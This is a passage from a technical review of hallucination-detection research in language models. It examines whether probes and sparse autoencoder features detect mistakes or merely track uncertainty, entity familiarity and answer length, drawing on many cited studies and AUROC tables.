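Sometimes a simple confidence measure matches a probe. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared passing and failing attempts at the same programming problem, so differences in problem difficulty could not explain the result. They mainly studied diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly revising partly masked text. On DiffuCoder-7B, the probe scored 0.842 and the best confidence measure 0.838. On Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token at a time, the probe scored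 0.677 and log probability 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison covers only 19 problems, and the team picked the best layer using the same scores it reported, which favours the probe. Miglani and colleagues reasonably conclude that the probe has no consistent advantage.

### Training a probe on uncertainty

If uncertainty is what datasets have in common, a probe trained to predict uncertainty should transfer better than one trained to predict mistakes. *Semantic Entropy Probes* tested this in 2024. For each question, the team recorded a hidden state from one answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high and low entropy and trained a linear probe to predict the group from the hidden state. Training did not require knowing which answers were correct.

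These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when tested on the dataset they were trained on, and better on new datasets. Their average advantage on new datasets was between 0.08 and 0.11 AUROC for short answers in four models. For long answers, it was 0.02 in one model and 0.06 in another.

This is the best direct evidence that uncertainty can help a detector transfer from one dataset to another. However, all four datasets contained factual questions, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to mathematics. The paper also suggests that correctness labels may be harder to learn because they depend on facts outside the model, whereas semantic entropy is a property of the model itself. If so, the uncertainty probes might transfer better partly because their training labels were cleaner.

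To check that the probe was measuring semantic entropy, the team gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's scores fell too. But the passage also supported the answers, so a detector of unsupported claims should have given lower scores as well. The experiment therefore can't show whether the probe was measuring semantic entropy or lack of support.

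### Controlling for uncertainty

A better test would apply a detector trained on names to sums and measure how much of its performance remains once uncertainty is controlled for. There are several ways to control for uncertainty, and each can correct too little or too much.

Matching, the most transparent method, pairs each wrong sum with a correct sum that has nearly the same token entropy and semantic entropy, then measures how often the detector scores the wrong one higher. In the worked example, however, the pure uncertainty detector still has an AUROC of 0.77 among answers with identical token entropy, because their true uncertainty differs. A result above chance therefore shows that a detector uses more than uncertainty only if the margin is wide or the matching uses much better measures of uncertainty.

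Matching can also throw out real evidence, because it discards very uncertain mistakes if no correct answer is equally uncertain. The uncertain correct answers it keeps are likely to include lucky guesses. If a model guesses a birth year and is right, the answer is labeled correct even though the model had little basis for it. Flagging such guesses would be sensible, but it would lower a detector's score.

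A linear regression on all the items predicts the detector's score from the uncertainty measures. This prediction is subtracted from the score, and the AUROC is computed on the residual. With the example's noisy token entropy and equal numbers of mistaken and correct items, the pure uncertainty detector still has an AUROC of 0.72 after the subtraction.

Regressing out uncertainty can remove too much of a detector's signal even when uncertainty is measured perfectly. Suppose a second detector tracks lack of support, mistakes raise its score by one standard deviation, and its score is unrelated to uncertainty among either correct or mistaken items. Its AUROC is 0.76. Across all items, though, its score and uncertainty are correlated because both are higher for mistakes. The fitted line has a slope of 0.24, and subtracting the line lowers the AUROC to 0.67. Estimating the slope separately within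 correct and mistaken items avoids this particular loss.

Erasure works on the hidden states instead of the score. LEACE can remove numerical labels such as entropy as well as two-way labels. The test would be to erase entropy from the states for both names and sums, reapply the detector, and see whether it still ranks wrong sums above right ones. The erasure has to be fitted on the sums too, because entropy may lie along different directions there. As with regression, the problem is that wrong answers have higher entropy, so erasing entropy also removes part of any direction that separates wrong from right, including one for lack of support. Erasure can also leave nonlinear traces of uncertainty.

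A fourth option is to test only on answers the model gives with high confidence. This means sampling each question repeatedly, keeping the questions where all the samples agree, and checking whether the detector still separates right answers from wrong ones. The approach avoids modelling how the detector's score depends on uncertainty, but it changes which mistakes are in the test. Confident mistakes may be the ones the model treats as well supported, so a detector that tracks unsupported claims rather than uncertainty could also fail on them. Errors in the answer key also tend to be concentrated among these mistakes, since a model is likely to repeat a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

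### Mistakes made with confidence

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) ran this last test on FinQA, a set of calculation questions about company filings. Three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters answered each question, and Wang counted an answer as confident if eight more samples agreed with it. Depending on the model, 15 to 23% of the confident answers were wrong. The table gives the AUROC for detecting these wrong answers.

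| Model | Best output signal | Output signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The output signals were three versions of log probability and the model's own rating of its answer. Even combined, they were close to useless when the model had copied the right numbers from the filing but calculated the wrong result, scoring 0.50 to 0.56. The probe scored 0.70 to 0.74 on the same mistakes. Wang also regressed every confidence measure out of the probe's score, and the remainder still correlated with correctness at 0.23 to 0.38.

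So these probes measure more than the uncertainty visible in the output, though they may still measure some uncertainty. An answer that the model gives 90% of the time has a 43% chance of appearing in all eight samples, so the confident group contains answers with different degrees of certainty. The probe before the answer achieves most of the full result, which suggests that much of the signal concerns the question rather than the mistake. A probe on a randomly initialized copy of Qwen3-8B reached 0.625 in a pilot that included both confident and uncertain answers, so part of any probe's score can come from the text itself.

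Wang's probes did not transfer well between FinQA and TAT-QA, another set of financial questions. Their AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and they usually did worse than the output signals on the new dataset. The probe's advantage on confident mistakes may therefore depend on something specific to each dataset, even though both are about company accounts. Wang did not report how the transferred probes did on confident answers alone, which is the result that matters most here.

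Obeso and colleagues could run the equivalent test on their original result. They could use the extra solutions they sampled for semantic entropy to find the problems on which the model always reaches the same final answer. If the entity detector still ranks wrong solutions above correct ones within that group, uncertainty over the final answer is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The group may contain few wrong solutions, so they would probably need more problems.

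A model can make a confident mistake because it never learned the right answer or because it failed to use what it had learned. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues tried to separate the two in *HACK* (2025). They treated a model as knowing an answer if it was right in all six attempts at a plain version of the question. They then changed the surrounding prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be truthful. The model then got 3 to 14% of the known questions wrong. One model had correctly answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox.

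The models made between 9 and 43% of these mistakes with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty (token probability, the gap between the two most probable tokens, or semantic entropy). To check the knowledge labels, Simhi and colleagues steered the models towards the average state for correct answers. This corrected 13 to 21% of the mistakes on known questions but only 5 to 7% of those on unknown questions. The labels therefore seem to capture a real difference, although steering left most mistakes in both groups uncorrected.

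Detectors that use certainty did well on mistakes overall but much worse on confident ones, while linear probes did only slightly worse on those. Part of this contrast comes from the test itself, because the team selected confident mistakes that certainty measures had missed, so other certainty measures would probably do poorly on them too. The probes' stability is more informative. A probe might succeed on these questions by detecting a conflict between the answer the model gives and the answer it has stored, much as Sun and colleagues' detectors could compare two sums. Such a probe would detect more than output uncertainty, but it wouldn't help with most invented citations.

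*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that all four types of detector it tested, including probes, had significant trouble with self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across many samples. As models get larger, these errors remain as common or become more so, while inconsistent errors become much rarer. Adding hidden states from a second model improved detection considerably, because different models often make different self-consistent errors.

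If a second model's states improve detection, the first model's states probably lack an accessible sign of those mistakes. That is hard to reconcile with a general marker of falsehood, but it fits a detector of either uncertainty or claims that the model itself treats as unsupported. The contrast with Wang's results may arise because FinQA puts the relevant filing in the prompt, which gives a model something to compare its answer with.

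Confident mistakes may be especially common in the chat models people use. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. The tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. When the team resampled these mistakes, the model named the same false entity again in 68% of cases. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) adds that as models learn to say when they are unsure, most of their remaining errors are confident.

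Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones. This can't be true of tuned models in general, since Obeso and colleagues found that semantic entropy did well on mathematics. But if tuning does hide uncertainty on factual questions, a probe can beat an entropy baseline there just by recovering uncertainty that is no longer visible in the output.

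### Features for uncertainty and for incorrectness

The studies above ask whether a detector does more than measure uncertainty. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for separate traces of uncertainty and incorrectness inside the model. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once:

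z = σ(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the hidden state, z lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction. W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b_pre and b_enc are vectors, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping z sparse. For Llama-3.1-8B, the autoencoder at each layer turns the 4,096 numbers in x into 32,768 possible features. Researchers hope that individual features correspond to recognizable properties more often than the original numbers do.

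The team ran Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on about 7,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured the entropy over the four options. The quarter of questions with the lowest entropy counted as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain. They left out the middle half. Two comparisons then sorted the features:

- Uncertain correct answers against confident correct answers. A feature that was more active for the uncertain ones counted as an uncertainty feature.
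- Confident wrong answers against confident correct answers. A feature that was more active for the wrong ones counted as an incorrectness feature.

Patel and colleagues call a feature "pure" if it passed only one comparison and "confounded" if it passed both. To see what the features do, they set some of them to zero while the model ran and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged.

| Feature class | Number in Llama | Number in Gemma | Effect of suppression in Llama |
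|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 700 | 7,766 | A single feature could cut accuracy by up to 10.2 points |
| Pure incorrectness | 255 | 3,778 | Accuracy changed by −0.03 points on average |
| Confounded | 102 | 934 | 55 selected features together raised accuracy by 1.1 points |

The result in the last row depends on how the features were selected. On the questions used for discovery, the team kept only confounded features whose removal lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. It then suppressed all 55 on a separate set of about 7,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.0%, and average entropy fell from 0.82 to 0.21. Suppressing random features selected in the same way had almost no effect. In Gemma, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points and entropy fell by about half. When the team selected features in Llama for lower entropy alone, accuracy fell by 10.8 points.

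When the team applied the same screening to the pure uncertainty features, 63 of the 160 it tested in Llama passed. Suppressing those 63 together lowered entropy by 0.38 and barely changed accuracy. So the paper's term for this class, "essential", fits some of its features much better than others.

The confounded features kept the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, so Patel and colleagues are too harsh in calling them detrimental. After suppression, the model was on average nearly as certain as one that gives a single option 96% of the probability (an entropy of about 0.2), but it still got 37% of the questions wrong.

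These features were also the most useful for detecting mistakes. A classifier using three of them, all from layer 18, had an AUROC of 0.787 on the separate questions, while pure incorrectness features stayed near chance. The team used the three-feature classifier to decide when Llama should abstain. With a threshold of 0.6 on the predicted chance of being correct, Llama answered 53% of the questions and got 81% of those right, compared with 62% when it answered everything. Giving Llama an "I don't know" option instead raised accuracy only to 64%, because it still answered 91%.

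Output entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.805, so abstaining based on a simple entropy threshold might well have worked as well as using the three features. This experiment supports the uncertainty hypothesis more than the paper's emphasis on separate features suggests, because the features that predict mistakes also track uncertainty.

This result doesn't show that models lack a separate sign of incorrectness. The confident group covers a quarter of the questions, and its wrong answers are probably somewhat less certain than its correct ones, so the comparison doesn't fully hold confidence constant. A feature that fails the uncertainty comparison may still be related to uncertainty. When the team split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's pure incorrectness features kept that label, and most of the others were relabeled as confounded. The team also tested thousands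 of features without correcting for the number of tests. A signal spread over many features could be undetectable in each of them but detectable by a probe on the full hidden state, which may be why Wang's probes did better on confident mistakes.

### Uncertainty as part of the representation

Someone who favours the shared-representation account can reply that uncertainty is part of how a model represents lack of support. A model can't check its claims against the world while it writes. When it hasn't learned a fact well, it spreads probability over several continuations instead of strongly favouring one, and that spread may be the main sign available to it that a claim lacks support. Controlling for uncertainty would then remove the representation that researchers are trying to find.

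The worked example is compatible with this reply. If the detector measures lack of support, and token entropy is a noisy consequence of it, all the numbers stay the same, including the 0.77 after matching. Researchers cannot distinguish the two descriptions by statistical adjustment on ordinary right and wrong answers, so they need cases where uncertainty has a cause other than lack of support.

One such case is a question with many good answers, such as "Name a prime number below 100." The model's answers will vary widely in meaning, but the correct ones are all supported. A detector of plain uncertainty should still give them high scores. The reply becomes much more plausible if the detector responds to uncertainty from missing knowledge but not to uncertainty from a free choice.

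In the opposite case, the model is certain of what to write but its answer lacks support. Researchers could create this case by instructing a model to answer "1912" whenever someone asks for a date, then asking about events from other years. A detector of output uncertainty should give the answer a low score, while a detector of unsupported claims should give it a high one. Scoring the same answer without the instruction would show how much of the difference comes from the number itself.

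The useful experiment for transfer is to remove uncertainty from the scores of a detector trained on names and see whether what is left still works on sums. If it does, uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, provided the measures of uncertainty are good enough. If only the part that tracks uncertainty transfers, the detector's success on mathematics gives no reason to think it learned anything more. The results so far weakly favor the second outcome, since probes trained on uncertainty transfer better than probes trained on correctness, and Wang's advantage on confident mistakes comes from probes that transfer poorly. But those results come from different models and tasks, and none of them involves a detector trained on names and tested on sums.

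## Rare tokens and unfamiliar entities

Most invented names appear rarely or never in the model's training data. A detector trained on invented names could therefore have learned to flag anything unfamiliar, and it would still do well on biographies and court cases. How this would help with mathematics is less clear, because wrong solutions seldom contain names.

### Rarity, improbability and familiarity

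A token is rare if it seldom appears in the training text, and improbable in context if the model gives it a low probability after the preceding words. Familiarity is how well the model recognizes the entity that the tokens name.

An unfamiliar entity can have a name made of common tokens. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) combines "Wilson" and "Brown" to name a basketball player who doesn't exist. A model can also be wrong about a very familiar entity. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a model writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. His name often appears near "Chicago", but he was born in Honolulu.

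| Statement | Rare tokens? | Improbable in context? | Unfamiliar subject? | Unsupported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in Honolulu | no | no | no | no |
| Obama was born in Chicago | no | not very | no | yes |
| Wilson Brown was born in Portland | no | yes, like any other city | yes | yes |
| An obscure real person's true birthplace | sometimes | usually | yes | no |

Most studies have to use proxies, because few companies publish their training text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, use perplexity to estimate how well the training text covers a statement. They checked this on OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and found that perplexity correlated strongly with how often a statement's word sequences occur in that data. The proxy works on average, but perplexity measures improbability in context, so it can't show whether a particular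 statement is odd because of its subject or its claim. Cheang and colleagues use a person's monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues test the model's familiarity with each entity directly, by asking it several questions.

### Mistakes about well-known people

Cheang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, 12,293 questions in all. They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person named. To measure this, they blocked attention from the name to the rest of the prompt and compared the model's output probabilities before (P) and after (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

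JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 when blocking the name changes nothing. If blocking the name moves the probabilities of two possible answers from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.275. If the probabilities only move from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.007.

A wrong answer counts as an associated hallucination if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one if it is below. Associated hallucinations draw on something the model has learned about the person, as with Obama and Chicago. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

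The hidden states of associated hallucinations look much like those of correct answers. By layer 25, the final-token states within each of these two groups had spread out, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2. The states of unassociated hallucinations stayed closer together, at about 0.5. Cheang and colleagues also computed the silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.40 between correct answers and unassociated hallucinations, but only 0.002 between correct answers and associated ones.

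The mix of answers depends heavily on how popular the person is. These are the figures for Llama in the lowest and highest of three popularity bins:

| Popularity | Correct | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated hallucinations make up about 1% of the mistakes about the least popular people and 29% of those about the most popular. So most mistakes are unassociated, even for the most popular people.

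The next table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of mistake from correct answers, again for Llama.

| Detector | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

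For Mistral, the final-token probe scores 0.92 and 0.63. Page views alone score 0.87 on unassociated mistakes, although they contain no information about the model or its answer. The probe on the person's name scores 0.91 using a hidden state the model computes before writing anything. Most of what these probes detect is therefore available from the subject of the question.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. Their labelling method contributes to this finding. If a model has spread its probability thinly over hundreds of names, blocking the subject can change little, so low-confidence mistakes tend to fall into the unassociated group. The associated group then contains mostly high-confidence mistakes, which the answer's probability unsurprisingly can't pick out.

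The 0.69 deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. Page views and answer probability both score about 0.5 on associated mistakes, so that comparison is roughly matched on popularity and confidence. The final-token probe still does better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72. It is therefore using something else in the hidden states, though that needn't be truth. It could be using the type of question, for example, since it can distinguish questions about birth dates from questions about mothers, and models may get the two wrong at different rates.

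Training the models to refuse had similar results. After Llama was trained to refuse questions that had produced unassociated mistakes, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It also refused 28% of the questions that had produced associated mistakes and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. So when Llama knew something about the person in the question, it was no more likely to refuse if its answer would have been wrong than if it would have been right. When it was trained on associated mistakes instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

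### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar entities. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the cases in between.

They then searched sparse autoencoder features at the last token of each name. A feature's unknown-entity score was the share of unknown entities on which it was active minus the share of known ones, so a feature active on 80% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. To find a general feature, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest. They chose a known-entity feature the same way. The unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and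 the film "20 Angry Men", while the known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

"Known" here means that the model answers correctly, so the search could just as easily have found features for expected accuracy as for familiarity. In a check that avoids this problem, the unknown-entity features were more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

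Ferrando and colleagues tested the features by adding them to the hidden states of Gemma's chat version. With the unknown-entity feature added, the 2-billion-parameter model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Editing the weights so that no part of the model could write along the feature's direction made refusals much rarer. With the known-entity feature added, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise refused to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model.

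The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Certain attention heads normally move facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt. Adding the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the entity was famous.

In a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer seem to be active by default in conversations, and features for known entities suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the default features stay active, and the model responds that it can't find a record of him. Strengthening the known-answer features makes it name a sport, apparently at random.

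The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made the model refuse to answer. In this case the model recognizes the person but lacks the particular fact, so a detector based on familiarity would probably miss the mistake.

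Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, question how much models rely on these features. They reproduced the steering result on Gemma 2 2B, raising abstentions on questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. But this kind of steering pushes the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When they set the feature near the top of its natural range, abstentions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error.

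Directions that use the whole hidden state had a larger effect. Che and Li subtracted the average state for known entities from the average for unknown ones, much as a simple probe would. In Llama 3.1 8B, they copied the position along this direction from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one. This reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention between the two. The reverse swap removed only 7% of it, so the model probably has other ways to register that an entity is unknown. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%.

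Explaining the model's refusals requires knowing whether the model uses these features. An error detector only needs them to be correlated with errors, so a linear probe can give weight to their directions even if nothing later in the model depends on them. Che and Li found that the known-entity feature separates known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity feature does so with an AUROC of 0.745.

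### How far familiarity could carry a detector

Based on the percentages from Cheang and colleagues, Llama would give wrong answers for 95 of 100 people from the lowest popularity bin and 48 of 100 from the highest. A detector that uses only a person's group would have an AUROC of roughly 0.79 on these 200 answers. Within either group, it gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Obeso and colleagues trained on material where this shortcut should work well. Their prompts covered narrow topics, and they counted claims as hallucinated when the label was "Insufficient Information", which included claims too obscure to verify. The shortcut should be somewhat less effective on their long answers, because a biography mixes true and false details about one person. But those details include other names, some more familiar than others.

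Unfamiliarity does less to explain how a detector catches false dates and quantities. The false date that a model gave for the shooting in *Riley v. California* is no more unusual than the real one. If the detector catches such errors as reliably as it catches invented people, it must be relying on more than the familiarity of the words. Reporting results separately for names, dates and quantities would be an easy way to check.

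### Controls for familiarity

The obvious control is to match on popularity by pairing each false claim with a true one about an equally popular subject. This has the same weaknesses as matching on uncertainty. Page views are a noisy measure of what a model has learned, and a model often lacks support for what it writes because the subject is unfamiliar.

Four kinds of test item separate the explanations more sharply:

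| Test item | Score if the detector reads unfamiliarity | Score if it reads lack of support |
|---|---|---|
| True claim about an obscure real entity | high | low |
| False claim about a famous entity | low | high |
| Claim that is true within a well-known story | low | depends on what counts as support |
| Claim about a made-up entity | high | high |

Obscure but real entities matter because models represent familiarity by degrees. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that the output of a single attention head separates obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993, even though the names were similar on the surface. A detector that had learned this distinction would wrongly flag many true statements about obscure entities.

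Che and Li varied familiarity while keeping the facts fixed. They asked 500 questions twice, once with an entity's common name and once with a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Accuracy was 11 points higher with the common name. Copying the full hidden state at the name from one prompt to the other recovered nearly all of the gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it. An error detector could be run on the same pairs. If the model gives the same correct answer both times and the detector's score rises with the alias, the detector is responding to the name.

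False claims about famous entities are easy to find because models often make them. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models to name the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. Depending on the topic, 40 to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones.

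Ni and colleagues conclude that models tend towards familiar entities when they hallucinate, but this doesn't hold for every topic. The median wrong birthplace appeared in 186 Wikipedia language editions, compared with 75 for the right one, but the median wrong director appeared in only 5, compared with 21. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers about songs, confidence rose with the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the song and the answer, with a partial correlation of 0.66, but for basketball players the correlation was only 0.04.

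A model can also go wrong when every entity is familiar and it has the facts it needs. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, plus a fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. The models made many of these errors even though they could answer separate questions about the deciding facts. A detector of unfamiliar entities should be close to useless on these mistakes.

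*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) provides suitable material on fictional and made-up entities. One of its fictional statements places Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, in the Pacific Ocean. Its synthetic statements concern places like Norminsk, whose names follow the letter patterns of real or fictional place names, so spelling alone should not reveal that they are made up.

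To test how stable a model's judgements are, Dies and colleagues put 100 of the statements, all of one type, before a question about a true statement that the model had previously accepted. For statements about cities, unfamiliar synthetic material led the median model to withdraw its acceptance about half the time, compared with 27% for fictional material. When they instead retrained a probe with the same statements labelled as true, it withdrew less than 2% of its earlier verdicts on cities.

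They also checked that the synthetic statements were less familiar, using the probability that models gave to the last part of each statement. This probability depends on the context, so it reflects the claim as well as the entity. On this measure, false statements about real entities ranked as more familiar than fictional statements that are true in their stories.

Models hallucinate more on some types of question than others, even when the subjects are equally unfamiliar. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) used 3,000 made-up subjects and found that the hallucination rate rose with a measure of how linear the relation in the question is inside the model, with a partial correlation of about 0.68 across four models. The correlation barely changed after controlling for the length of the names and prompts, and the association also held under separate controls for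 how real the names sounded. Test items matched on popularity should therefore also be matched on question type.

### What rarity would have to mean in mathematics

A detector that flagged only unfamiliar people, places and works should detect mathematical errors about as well as guessing would. Obeso and colleagues reported an AUROC of about 0.85, which the hypothesis can explain only if the detector responds to unusual numbers or steps as it does to unfamiliar names.

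The detector is unlikely to have learned to flag rare tokens. The Llama 3 tokenizer splits numbers into groups of at most three digits, so even a number that never occurs in the training text consists of common tokens. Symbols such as "=" and "√" are also common.

Improbability in context is a more promising explanation, but the perplexity baseline already measures it and did worse than the linear probe on mathematics for both models. The hidden states may contain more information about improbability than perplexity captures, but that possibility falls under the uncertainty hypothesis and doesn't depend on familiarity.

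The remaining possibility is that the detector picks up the model's familiarity with entire numbers or steps. Answers to competition problems tend to be tidy, so a mistake may produce something like 347/19 where the correct solution has 18. A model may also make more errors when the problem itself contains unusual numbers. Haller and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Razeghi and colleagues that models reason better about numbers when the training text covers the prompt well. If models represent the unfamiliarity of 347/19 along the same direction as the unfamiliarity of an unknown name, a detector trained on names would transfer to these errors.

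Evidence supports only parts of this chain. Rarity in training text does correlate with numerical mistakes, and models do have directions for unfamiliar names. But none of these studies measured whether the numbers in wrong solutions are more unusual than those in correct ones, or whether unusual numbers activate the features for unknown entities, so the link between names and numbers is conjecture.

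*No Answer Needed* provides some indirect evidence that a detector may track familiarity in a broader sense than recognising names. Its trivia-trained probes predicted success on simple sums, which contain no names. Easy sums such as 5 plus 2 also appear most often in text, so either familiarity or difficulty could explain the result.

Other results count against it. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) compared detection scores computed from a model's hidden states and attention. The scores that worked best on mathematics reached an AUROC of 0.92 for the most severe errors. A different score worked best on history, reaching 0.75. Mathematics errors were easiest to detect at layers 30 and 31, and history errors at layers 14 to 16. Ferrando and colleagues also found their most general entity features in the middle layers. But counting errors resembled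 history errors in both which score worked best and which layers did, so the difference isn't simply between names and numbers.

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), models had to recall the numerical codes that identify medical concepts, and the errors were invented codes. A concept's frequency was almost uncorrelated (−0.04) with how often models invented its code. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the paper measured frequency in hospital discharge summaries, which may not reflect how often the codes occur in training text. A few very common concepts can also dominate a correlation based on raw counts.

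Unusual text could even make transfer harder. Haller and colleagues altered true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them, then trained new probes on the altered versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUROC on simple factual statements started at 0.96 or more and fell as perplexity rose. Translation lowered it sharply without raising perplexity, so high perplexity can't be the only cause. A detector's signal might also weaken on a page of dense algebra, even if the model represents that a claim there is unsupported.

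The detector might also rely on a broader feature that Ferrando and colleagues found separately from the entity features. At the end of a question, before the answer begins, this feature predicted wrong answers about films, cities and songs with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation." A feature for missing information could well be active during a calculation that the model can't complete. But a detector that relied on it would not be measuring the familiarity of names, so its success on a new kind of mistake would support one of the other explanations.

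The conjecture about numbers is easy to test. Researchers could compare right and wrong answers to the same problem, which would hold both the difficulty and the numbers in the question constant. They could also compare a correct sum that has unusual numbers, such as 8,317 + 4,956 = 13,273, with a wrong sum that has round ones, such as 20 + 30 = 60. A detector that responds to unusual numbers should give the correct sum the higher error score.

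## Length, wording and other cues in the text

If wrong solutions are longer than correct ones, a detector can rank them higher without responding to mistakes. Obeso and colleagues scored each mathematics solution by its highest-scoring token, and a longer solution has more tokens that might score highly by chance. Wording could have a similar effect if wrong answers tend to contain particular phrases.

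### How length produces false alarms

Suppose each token in a correct solution has an independent 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is then 1 − 0.999^n, which is 26% for a 300-token solution and 59% for a 900-token one.

Harder problems tend to draw longer solutions, and more of those solutions are wrong. Take 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones:

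| Problems | Tokens per solution | Wrong | Correct | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 300 | 10 | 90 | 26% |
| Hard | 900 | 60 | 40 | 59% |

The detector flags wrong and correct solutions at the same rate in each row, but overall it flags 55% of the wrong solutions and 36% of the correct ones. Its AUROC is also above 0.5. If the token scores are pure noise, each of the 1,200 tokens in a pair of one long and one short solution is equally likely to have the highest score, so the long solution gets the higher score in 900/1,200, or 75%, of such pairs. Over all pairs of wrong and correct solutions, the AUROC is 0.64.

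Chance peaks probably can't explain all of the linear probe's score of about 0.85 on mathematics, because wrong solutions would have to be nearly six times as long as correct ones. Neighbouring tokens are also likely to have similar scores, which leaves fewer independent chances of a false alarm. But hidden states carry information about position, so a probe's scores could rise steadily through a text. In the example, a detector that ranked solutions purely by length would have an AUROC of 0.77. Averaging the token scores instead of taking the highest would remove the effect of chance peaks, but not the effect of a steady rise.

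### How well length does alone

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested whether answer length alone can detect errors. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from three factual datasets, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The paper compared established detectors with the length of one answer, the average length of ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. One established detector, Eigenscore, measures how widely the hidden states of the sampled answers spread out. The table gives the average AUROC when the prompt included five example answers.

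| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of length | 0.751 | 0.610 |

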